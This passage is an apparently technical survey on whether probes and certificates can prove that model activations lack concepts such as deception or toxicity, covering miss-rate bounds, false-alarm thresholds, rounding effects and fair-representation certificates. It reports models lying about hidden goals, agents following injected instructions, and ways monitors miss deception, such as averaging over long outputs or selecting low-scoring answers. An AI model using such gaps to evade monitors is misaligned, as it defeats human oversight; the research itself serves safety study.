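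Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. One is to look for known falsehoods, as Hollinsworth and colleagues later did. This is easier to study, but still requires knowing what the model believes and deciding whether fiction counts. Fine-tuning a belief into a model also requires checking that the model really holds it. The free-plan denials are an example. Studying agents in more natural settings gives more evidence about their beliefs, since what an agent does can contradict what it says, but its actions also have more possible explanations.

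Researchers can also label deception using the model's written reasoning, which sometimes states an intention to deceive, but this method labels all other deception as honest. If a model deceives 100 times and writes down its intention 80 times, a probe that catches only those 80 appears to miss none but actually misses 20%. The hidden-goal tests in *Telling FIBS* have a similar limitation. The probes had no access to the model's reasoning, but the tests kept only lies that a monitor had flagged from it, so they don't measure how often the probes miss lies that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

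A last option is to train a detector on simple deception and hope that it also works on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues claim that nobody can currently test whether it does, but they don't claim that it would fail.

Nanda has also argued more broadly that researchers who study a network's internals can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis. To show that the network contains no mechanism for deception, however, they would have to rule out that they had overlooked one. Even if they understood 99.9% of the network, the mechanism could be in the rest. One reply is that they could then run only the part they understand. Critics object that current explanations account for much less than 99.9% even of the small parts of a network they cover, and that many individually understandable pieces might still combine in unexpected ways. Nanda concludes that methods based on a network's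 internals are useful as one imperfect safeguard among several, but unlikely to be highly reliable on their own.

A probe bound is a narrow case of this problem, since the model may represent deception in a way that the probe doesn't read.

### What zero misses can show

Suppose that we do have 100 cases that are certainly deceptive, and a probe catches all of them at a threshold fixed in advance. If the true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of catching all 100 is (1 − p)^100. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

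p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%.

A probe that catches all 100 deceptive answers in a test could still have a miss rate of about 3% and miss about 295 of the next 10,000. If it misses none of n cases, the upper limit on its miss rate is roughly 3/n, so lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a miss.

Independence is a strong assumption because the 700 SHADE-Arena runs come from only 14 scenarios, and a probe may succeed or fail on all the runs of one scenario together. If that happened in every scenario, catching everything would count as 14 successes rather than several hundred, and the upper limit on the miss rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/14), or about 19%.

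The limit also applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. Kezins and colleagues' Llama toxicity classifier caught all 100 harmful texts in one evaluation, but gave a score near zero to at least one of 10,000 others. A verified region might contain only inputs like that one, in which case the miss rate there would be 100% even if the 3% limit held on the original distribution. If an adversary or a training process selects for deceptive answers that score low, the limit no longer applies to the cases we care about.

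### Certified thresholds limit false alarms

Statistical guarantees for deployed probes usually concern false alarms rather than missed detections. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) sets thresholds so that, with 95% confidence, a new harmless case raises an alarm at most 5% or 10% of the time.

The simplest version takes m independent harmless cases and uses their highest score as the threshold. Let s be the score that 5% of harmless cases exceed. The threshold is below s only if all m cases score below s, which has probability 0.95^m. This probability is less than 5% with 59 cases, so 59 is the minimum needed to limit false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence. For a 10% limit, the minimum is 29. This is the zero-miss calculation applied to harmless cases, and as Gao points out, it does not measure how many harmful cases the probe catches.

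That number can be very low. In one of Gao's tests, an AI agent reads a document that contains malicious instructions, and the probe predicts whether the agent will follow them. One version of the probe had an AUC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 harmful cases at the threshold certified for 5% false alarms. By the same calculation, its miss rate on such cases is at least 92%, with 95% confidence.

Gao classes this test as having insufficient data because it had fewer than the minimum of 40 harmful cases he had planned for. This version of the probe also wasn't the main one in the study. In two other tests, on high-stakes requests and on predicting refusals, monitors that combined activations with the visible text had AUCs of 0.957 and 0.935 but missed 36% and 28% of positive cases at the 5% threshold. None of the tests involved deception.

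Even the limit on false alarms depends on the test data resembling the calibration data. In the test with malicious instructions, two monitors with thresholds certified for a 10% false alarm limit had rates of 18.7% and 20.0%, which Gao attributes to differences between the two datasets. A fourth test had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, fewer than the minimum of 29, so no threshold could be certified. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm and caught no harmful cases.

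To prove absence, we would reverse the procedure and set the threshold t to the lowest score among 59 independent cases known to be deceptive. With 95% confidence, at most 5% of new deceptive cases from the same source would then score below t. This is a statistical form of the linking premise, and a verifier could try to prove that the probe's score stays below t. But the procedure requires labelled cases, which Smith and colleagues say are missing for strategic deception. One unusually low score among the 59 would also lower t and might make the bound impossible to prove.

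### Long texts and changing arithmetic

Developers already use probes to monitor deployed models for misuse. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) cites work on Google's Gemini by János Kramár and colleagues (2026) as one example. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite the Gemini work for probes designed to remain reliable on long contexts. Yoo and Skapars cite it for the finding that probes that do well on familiar data can perform unevenly on new data.

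A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a lie in a long response. Suppose the threshold is 0, the ten tokens of a lie score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. In a response of 20 tokens, the average is 2 and the probe detects the lie. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the average is −0.94 and the probe misses it. A proof that the average stays below 0 would be correct for a region of such long responses, even though each contains a lie whose tokens score above the threshold.

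Using the highest score instead of the average would catch the lie at any length, but it gives harmless tokens more chances to raise an alarm. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm, 1,000 tokens raise at least one 63% of the time. Raising the threshold to prevent this makes misses more likely again.

A deployed model also doesn't always compute the same activations for the same input. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum, and that order can depend on how many requests they process at once. Khatri measured the effect on probes for sentiment and spam in three language models. When the probe read only the prompt, changing the number of simultaneous requests or the numerical format changed 0.076% of its verdicts. While the model was generating text, up to 2.8% of verdicts changed.

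Most of the second effect came from changes in the text. Rounding sometimes changes which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks, after which the text diverges. Where the text diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with at most 0.15% where it stayed the same. The changes went in both directions about equally often, so they produced both misses and false alarms but hardly affected the probe's overall accuracy.

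A proof about exact arithmetic needs a margin for rounding error. If rounding changes an activation by a vector e, the score of a probe with weight vector w changes by w·e, which is at most ‖w‖‖e‖. Khatri found that in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the number of simultaneous requests typically moved activations by about 1% of their length. For an activation of length 100 and a probe of length 0.1, that could change the score by up to 0.1, so the proven maximum should be at least 0.1 below the threshold. A guarantee would need a larger margin, because 1% is a typical value and not a maximum. If rounding changes the generated text, no such margin is enough, and the region covered by the proof must also include the changed text.

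In another 16-bit format, float16, one of the models, Gemma 3 4B, produced numbers too large to represent, and most of its recorded activations became "not a number". Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, comparing such a value with a threshold always gives "false". A monitor that raises an alarm when the score is at or above t would therefore raise none for these activations, unless its developers had added a check for invalid values.

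## Certificates that cover every possible readout

Even a very accurate probe is only one readout, and another might find what it misses. To show that activations carry little information about a concept, we need a limit on how well any readout could recover it. Research on fair representation learning has produced certificates that give such a limit. In that field, one party encodes personal data before sharing it, so that nobody who uses the codes can recover an attribute such as sex or age.

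### The best balanced accuracy of any readout

Let p₁ be the distribution of activations when the concept is present, and p₀ the distribution when it is absent. A readout's balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on inputs with the concept and its accuracy on inputs without it. Guessing gives 50%, no matter how rare the concept is.

Suppose the activation can take only finitely many values. At each value z, the readout can output "present", which adds ½p₁(z) to its balanced accuracy, or "absent", which adds ½p₀(z). The best readout picks whichever is larger, so its balanced accuracy is

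½ Σ max(p₀(z), p₁(z)).

The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the distance between them. Since p₀ and p₁ each sum to 1, the best balanced accuracy is

½(1 + TV), where TV = ½ Σ |p₁(z) − p₀(z)|.

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For continuous activations, an integral replaces the sum. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) proves that choosing the more probable class is still optimal in that case.

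A TV of 0 means the activation is statistically independent of the concept, which *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calls perfect erasure. *MUtE* (2026) points out that an encoder can achieve this trivially by giving every input the same code, so a useful method must also preserve other information.

For example, suppose the activation is a single number, normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 0.1 when the concept is present and −0.1 when it is absent. The best possible readout of this number, even allowing neural networks of any size, outputs "present" when the number is positive. Its balanced accuracy is Φ(0.1), or about 54%, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so the TV is about 0.08.

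A limit on one number doesn't extend to the whole activation. Activations in GPT-2 small have 768 coordinates. If the coordinates were independent and the concept shifted each of them in this way, a readout that adds them up would have a balanced accuracy of Φ(0.1 × √768), or 99.7%.

A probe bound restricts only the projection onto the probe's weights. In the example with two types of input, the probe always scores 0 on type B, where h₂ reveals the concept completely and the TV is 1. The TV is also 1 in the exactly-one example, even though linear guardedness holds.

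A TV certificate also covers later computation, because applying a classifier to the activation and then reading the classifier's output is itself a readout of the activation. The kind of leak that Ravfogel and colleagues found through classifiers with many classes therefore can't exceed the certified limit.

But the limit is an average over a population of inputs. A TV of 0.08 could also arise if the activation revealed the concept perfectly in 8% of cases and not at all in the rest. Within that 8%, the TV would be 1.

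Inputs may still contain the concept when the TV is low. Any readout's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most the TV. With a TV of 0.08, a probe that catches 95% of toxic texts must also flag at least 87% of harmless ones. So if a certificate shows that the activations hide toxicity, the same activations can't be used to show that a text is harmless.

### Encoders with computable densities

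To calculate the TV, we need to know how likely each code is with and without the attribute. For an ordinary neural network this is intractable, because many inputs can produce the same code and we would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. Balunović and colleagues avoid this with normalizing flows, which are neural networks that can be run backwards. Each code z then comes from exactly one input x in each group, and

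log p(z) = log p(x) + log |det(dx/dz)|.

The last term corrects for how much the network stretches or compresses the space around x.

Fair Normalizing Flows (FNF) trains one encoder for each group, with the aim of giving both groups' codes the same distribution. In a synthetic example, one group's points lie around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and the other's around (−3, −3) and (3, −3). Reversing the signs of both coordinates for the second group makes the distributions identical. A task that depends on whether a point's two original coordinates have the same sign remains easy, because the sign of the code's first coordinate gives the answer. Adversarial training rarely found such a solution in 100 runs.

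For records made up of categories, such as education and occupation, the encoder gets the best pairing by sorting each group's possible records by probability and giving records of equal rank the same code. Suppose three kinds of record have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 among women, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 among men. The TV is 0.4, so the best readout of sex is right 70% of the time. FNF pairs 0.5 with 0.5, 0.3 with 0.4, and 0.2 with 0.1, which lowers the TV to 0.1 and the best readout's accuracy to 55%. This can pair people with very different incomes, so in practice the method gives up some protection to keep income predictions accurate.

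Balunović and colleagues tested FNF on the Adult census dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 and the attribute to hide is sex. They compared it with three methods based on adversarial training. The table shows how accurately adversaries recovered sex from the codes.

| Method | Income accuracy | Adversary used in training | Different adversary | Limit for any adversary |
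|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 85.99% | 66.68% | 74.50% | none |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.90% | 50.00% | 85.18% | none |
| LAFTR | 86.09% | 72.05% | 84.58% | none |
| FNF | 84.43% | not applicable | 59.56% | 61.12% |

MaxEnt-ARL seemed to hide sex perfectly until someone tested it with a different adversary. FNF lost about 1.5 points of accuracy in predicting income, but it gave a limit on how well any adversary could predict sex, and that limit was only slightly above what an actual adversary achieved.

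Accuracy falls much more when the task and the attribute are closely related. In a dataset about crime in US communities, the task is to predict whether a community's violent crime is above the median, and the attribute is its racial composition. Crime was above the median in 71% of one group's communities and 18% of the other's. Reducing the TV from 1.00 to 0.23 lowered accuracy from 85% to 69%. Some loss was unavoidable, because the actual rates differ by 53 points between the groups, and with a TV of 0.23 a classifier's rates of "above the median" predictions can differ by at most 23.

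The guarantee holds only for the input distributions that the user supplies, which Balunović and colleagues had to estimate from data. They prove that if each estimate is within a total variation (TV) distance of ε/2 of the true distribution, the true TV exceeds the calculated one by at most ε. But they say that computing ε is often intractable. Their evidence that the estimates were good enough is that the neural networks they trained as adversaries stayed within the limits.

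They also removed features from the data to make the distributions easier to estimate. This lowered accuracy on a dataset of health insurance records from 80.1% to 76.1% before they had hidden anything. They kept only three features in the law school dataset.

### Encoders with finitely many codes

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need to estimate a density by allowing the encoder only a finite number of codes. The encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people into cells with questions such as whether they are older than 24 and have a degree. Everyone in a cell gets the same code, so the only information a readout has about a person is which cell they are in.

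Let s be the overall share of people with the attribute and sᵢ the share in cell i. The best balanced accuracy is then

Σ P(cell i) · max( sᵢ/(2s), (1 − sᵢ)/(2(1 − s)) ).

If half of all people have the attribute and there are two equally common cells, with shares of 60% and 40%, this gives 60%. These shares can be estimated by counting, and the error in a count has a known limit. (With real-valued codes, almost every person would have a unique code, and each share would be estimated from a single case.)

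The certificate combines three limits, each calculated from a different part of the data. One covers the overall share s, another the share in each cell, and the last the average over cells. Together they hold with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution of the data and whatever classifier someone later trains on the codes. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people sampled from a cell have the attribute. If we allow a 1% chance of error, the upper limit on the true share is about 63.6%. If the same held in both cells, the correction would raise the certified TV from 0.20 to about 0.27.

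On the health records, the task was to predict a score for how many serious illnesses a patient has while hiding whether the patient is over 60. For one encoder, a classifier trained on the codes had an accuracy of 79.3%, and its rate of positive predictions differed by 26.2 percentage points between the age groups. Jovanović and colleagues certified that this gap could not exceed 39.1 points for any classifier that uses the codes. By the formula above, no readout could identify the age group with a balanced accuracy above about 70%. They trained 24 more classifiers on the same codes, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below the certified limit.

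They also used codes from this dataset to predict five medical conditions. For each condition, they reported the most accurate classifier whose predictions differed by at most 20 points between the age groups, and the most accurate with a difference of at most 5 points. The limits in the table follow from the certificates for the corresponding codes.

| Condition | Limit on reading age (20-point gap) | Accuracy | Limit on reading age (5-point gap) | Accuracy |
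|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISCHRT | 86.5% | 79.3% | 78.5% | 78.7% |
| NEUMENT | 86.0% | 73.2% | 71.5% | 72.1% |
| ARTHSPIN | 77.5% | 74.4% | 56.0% | 69.5% |
| METAB3 | 74.0% | 69.8% | 56.0% | 66.1% |
| MSC2A3 | 74.0% | 67.4% | 56.0% | 63.0% |

For MISCHRT, one classifier had a gap of at most 5 points, but another readout of the same codes might recover age with 78.5% balanced accuracy. A classifier's fairness is therefore weak evidence that its input contains little information about the attribute.

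More data makes the certificates tighter. They were tighter on income data from the entire United States, with 1.4 million training examples, than on the California subset, with 166,000.

### A successor with a limit chosen in advance

FARE's users can't directly choose the value it certifies. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FRG, which lets the user set a maximum gap and a confidence level. FRG trains an encoder on one part of the data, along with an adversary that predicts the attribute from the codes. It then measures the adversary's gap on held-out data and calculates an upper confidence limit for it. If that limit exceeds the user's maximum, FRG returns "No Solution Found" instead of an encoder.

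FRG's guarantee assumes an optimal adversary, but the one used in practice may not be optimal. The confidence limit covers sampling error but not the possibility that a better adversary exists. In the exactly-one example, a linear adversary would find a gap of at most 0.5, although the true maximum is 1. The kernel erasers that failed against unfamiliar classifiers are a reason to take this possibility seriously.

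In tests on three datasets with a confidence level of 90%, FRG kept the gap below the chosen maximum in at least 90% of runs, and it usually predicted more accurately than the other methods that did so. Each setting had only 20 runs, so even a setting without failures could have a true failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Luo and colleagues object that FARE's certified bounds are often several times larger than the gap the user wanted, but those bounds cover every classifier without assuming that anyone has found the best one.

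Luo and colleagues suggest extending FRG to concept erasure, where methods such as Saillenfest and Lemberger's minimize only an estimate of the difference between the two distributions.

### Why this doesn't carry over to a trained language model

FNF and FARE can certify a limit on accuracy because their designers restricted the encoder to make this possible. A language model's layers have no such restriction. If different prompts give different activations, as Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies, then the last activation determines the prompt, and the TV is exactly 1 for any concept that the prompt determines. Any limit below 100% would then be false, however it was computed.

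One could sort a model's activations into cells and apply FARE's calculation to the cell numbers. Jovanović and colleagues did something similar with clusters of tabular data, and the calculation worked, but the results were much worse than with their decision trees. For a language model, the certificate would cover only the cell number, while the later layers use the full activation. Replacing each activation with a single value per cell would fix this but severely limit the model. If the last activation were replaced this way using 200 cells, the most that FARE's trees were allowed, the model could produce only 200 different sets of next-token probabilities.

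For concepts that the prompt doesn't fully determine, the TV may be below 1, but calculating it requires the densities of the activations. These are unknown, and estimating densities in hundreds or thousands of dimensions is far harder than estimating them for tables with a few columns. FNF's encoders also require each input's group label in advance. That is reasonable for sex in a census record, but someone trying to find out whether a text is toxic doesn't have that label.

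A probe usually reads one token position, and a certificate for that position can miss a concept spread over several. Suppose that in the exactly-one example, h₁ is the activation at one position and h₂ is the activation at another. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability whether or not the concept is present, so the TV at each position is 0 and no readout of a single position, however complex, can do better than chance. But the two activations together determine whether the concept is present, and an attention head in the next layer can combine them.

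A certificate would therefore have to cover all positions jointly. Even editing every position at one layer might not be enough when the model generates text, because each new token starts at the first layer, where it can attend to the prompt's unedited activations.

### Certifying that the output ignores a concept

We could accept that the activations contain the concept and try to prove that the model doesn't use it. This requires a bound on how far the output moves when only the concept changes. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) proves statements of this kind for individual fairness, which means that similar people get similar decisions.

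The user first writes a formula φ(x, x′) that is true when two people count as similar. For example, it might require all their categories except race to match and their numerical features, such as income, to differ by at most α. The proof for a person x then has two steps:

1. A solver finds the largest distance ε by which any coordinate of the code can change when x is replaced by a similar person.
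2. A solver checks that every code in the box of half-width ε around x's code leads to the same decision.

If both steps succeed, everyone similar to x gets the same decision as x. Like a probe bound, this guarantee covers every point in a set, but it applies to the model's output.

Suppose the code consists of an income score x and the number 0.1c, where c encodes race as 0 or 1. The model approves a loan if the two numbers add up to more than 0.5. Changing c moves the code by 0.1, so ε is 0.1.

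| Income score x (with c = 0) | Sum if c = 0 | Sum if c = 1 | Range of sums in the box | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 to 1.00 | proved |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.45 to 0.85 | not proved, though true |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.25 to 0.65 | false |

At an income score of 0.80, the decision provably doesn't depend on race, yet anyone can read race from the second number. Proving that the decision doesn't use race therefore doesn't show that the code contains no information about it. The proof also covers only this decision, and a different classifier could use the same code to discriminate.

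Ruoss and colleagues trained encoders to keep similar people's codes close together and compared them with encoders trained only for accuracy. The table shows results for a formula that allows differences in both categorical and numerical features.

| Dataset | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, fair training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, fair training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 47.5% | 97.6% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
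| Health | 24.7% | 97.3% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| German | 68.0% | 95.5% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| Compas | 30.9% | 75.6% | 65.6% | 63.7% |
| Crime | 6.2% | 63.3% | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Law School | 11.6% | 28.9% | 84.4% | 84.5% |

The ordinary encoders better indicate what to expect from a model trained for another purpose. For most of the datasets, fewer than half of the people could be certified. The networks were also tiny, with at most one hidden layer of 20 neurons.

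With a language model, one would also have to decide how much change in the output counts as use, because almost any change to a prompt shifts the next-token probabilities slightly. Ruoss and colleagues' framework allows for this by letting the user require two outputs to be close instead of equal.

The harder requirement is φ, the formula that specifies which inputs differ only in the concept. Even when a table of personal data has a column for race, other columns can correlate with it, and a formula that holds them fixed doesn't test whether the model uses them as substitutes for race. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that a well-meaning regulator could build unconscious biases into the formula.

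Image datasets often don't record attributes such as race or age, so Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, use an image-generating model to define which individuals count as similar. They report that their method increased certified individual fairness by up to 90%. But the certificate depends on whether the model changes the attribute correctly and leaves everything else alone, which is another unproved link between a learned model and a concept.

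It is unclear what the right pairs of texts would be for toxicity. Rewriting an insult as a polite criticism changes its tone, its wording and often its meaning, so a model might respond differently for reasons unrelated to toxicity. Suitable pairs are even harder to construct for deception. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, the same denial of a hidden goal was a lie from one version of a model and the truth from another, so no edit to the text could change only whether it was a lie.

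One could try to avoid the problem by specifying the change in the activations, and proving that the output stays nearly the same when the activation moves a certain distance along a probe's weight vector. This would show that the output barely depends on that direction, but not that it barely depends on the concept. In the example with two types of input, suppose the model's output is h₂. A verifier can prove that, for every activation, moving along h₁, the direction the probe reads, never changes the output. But on type B, the output is still 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent.
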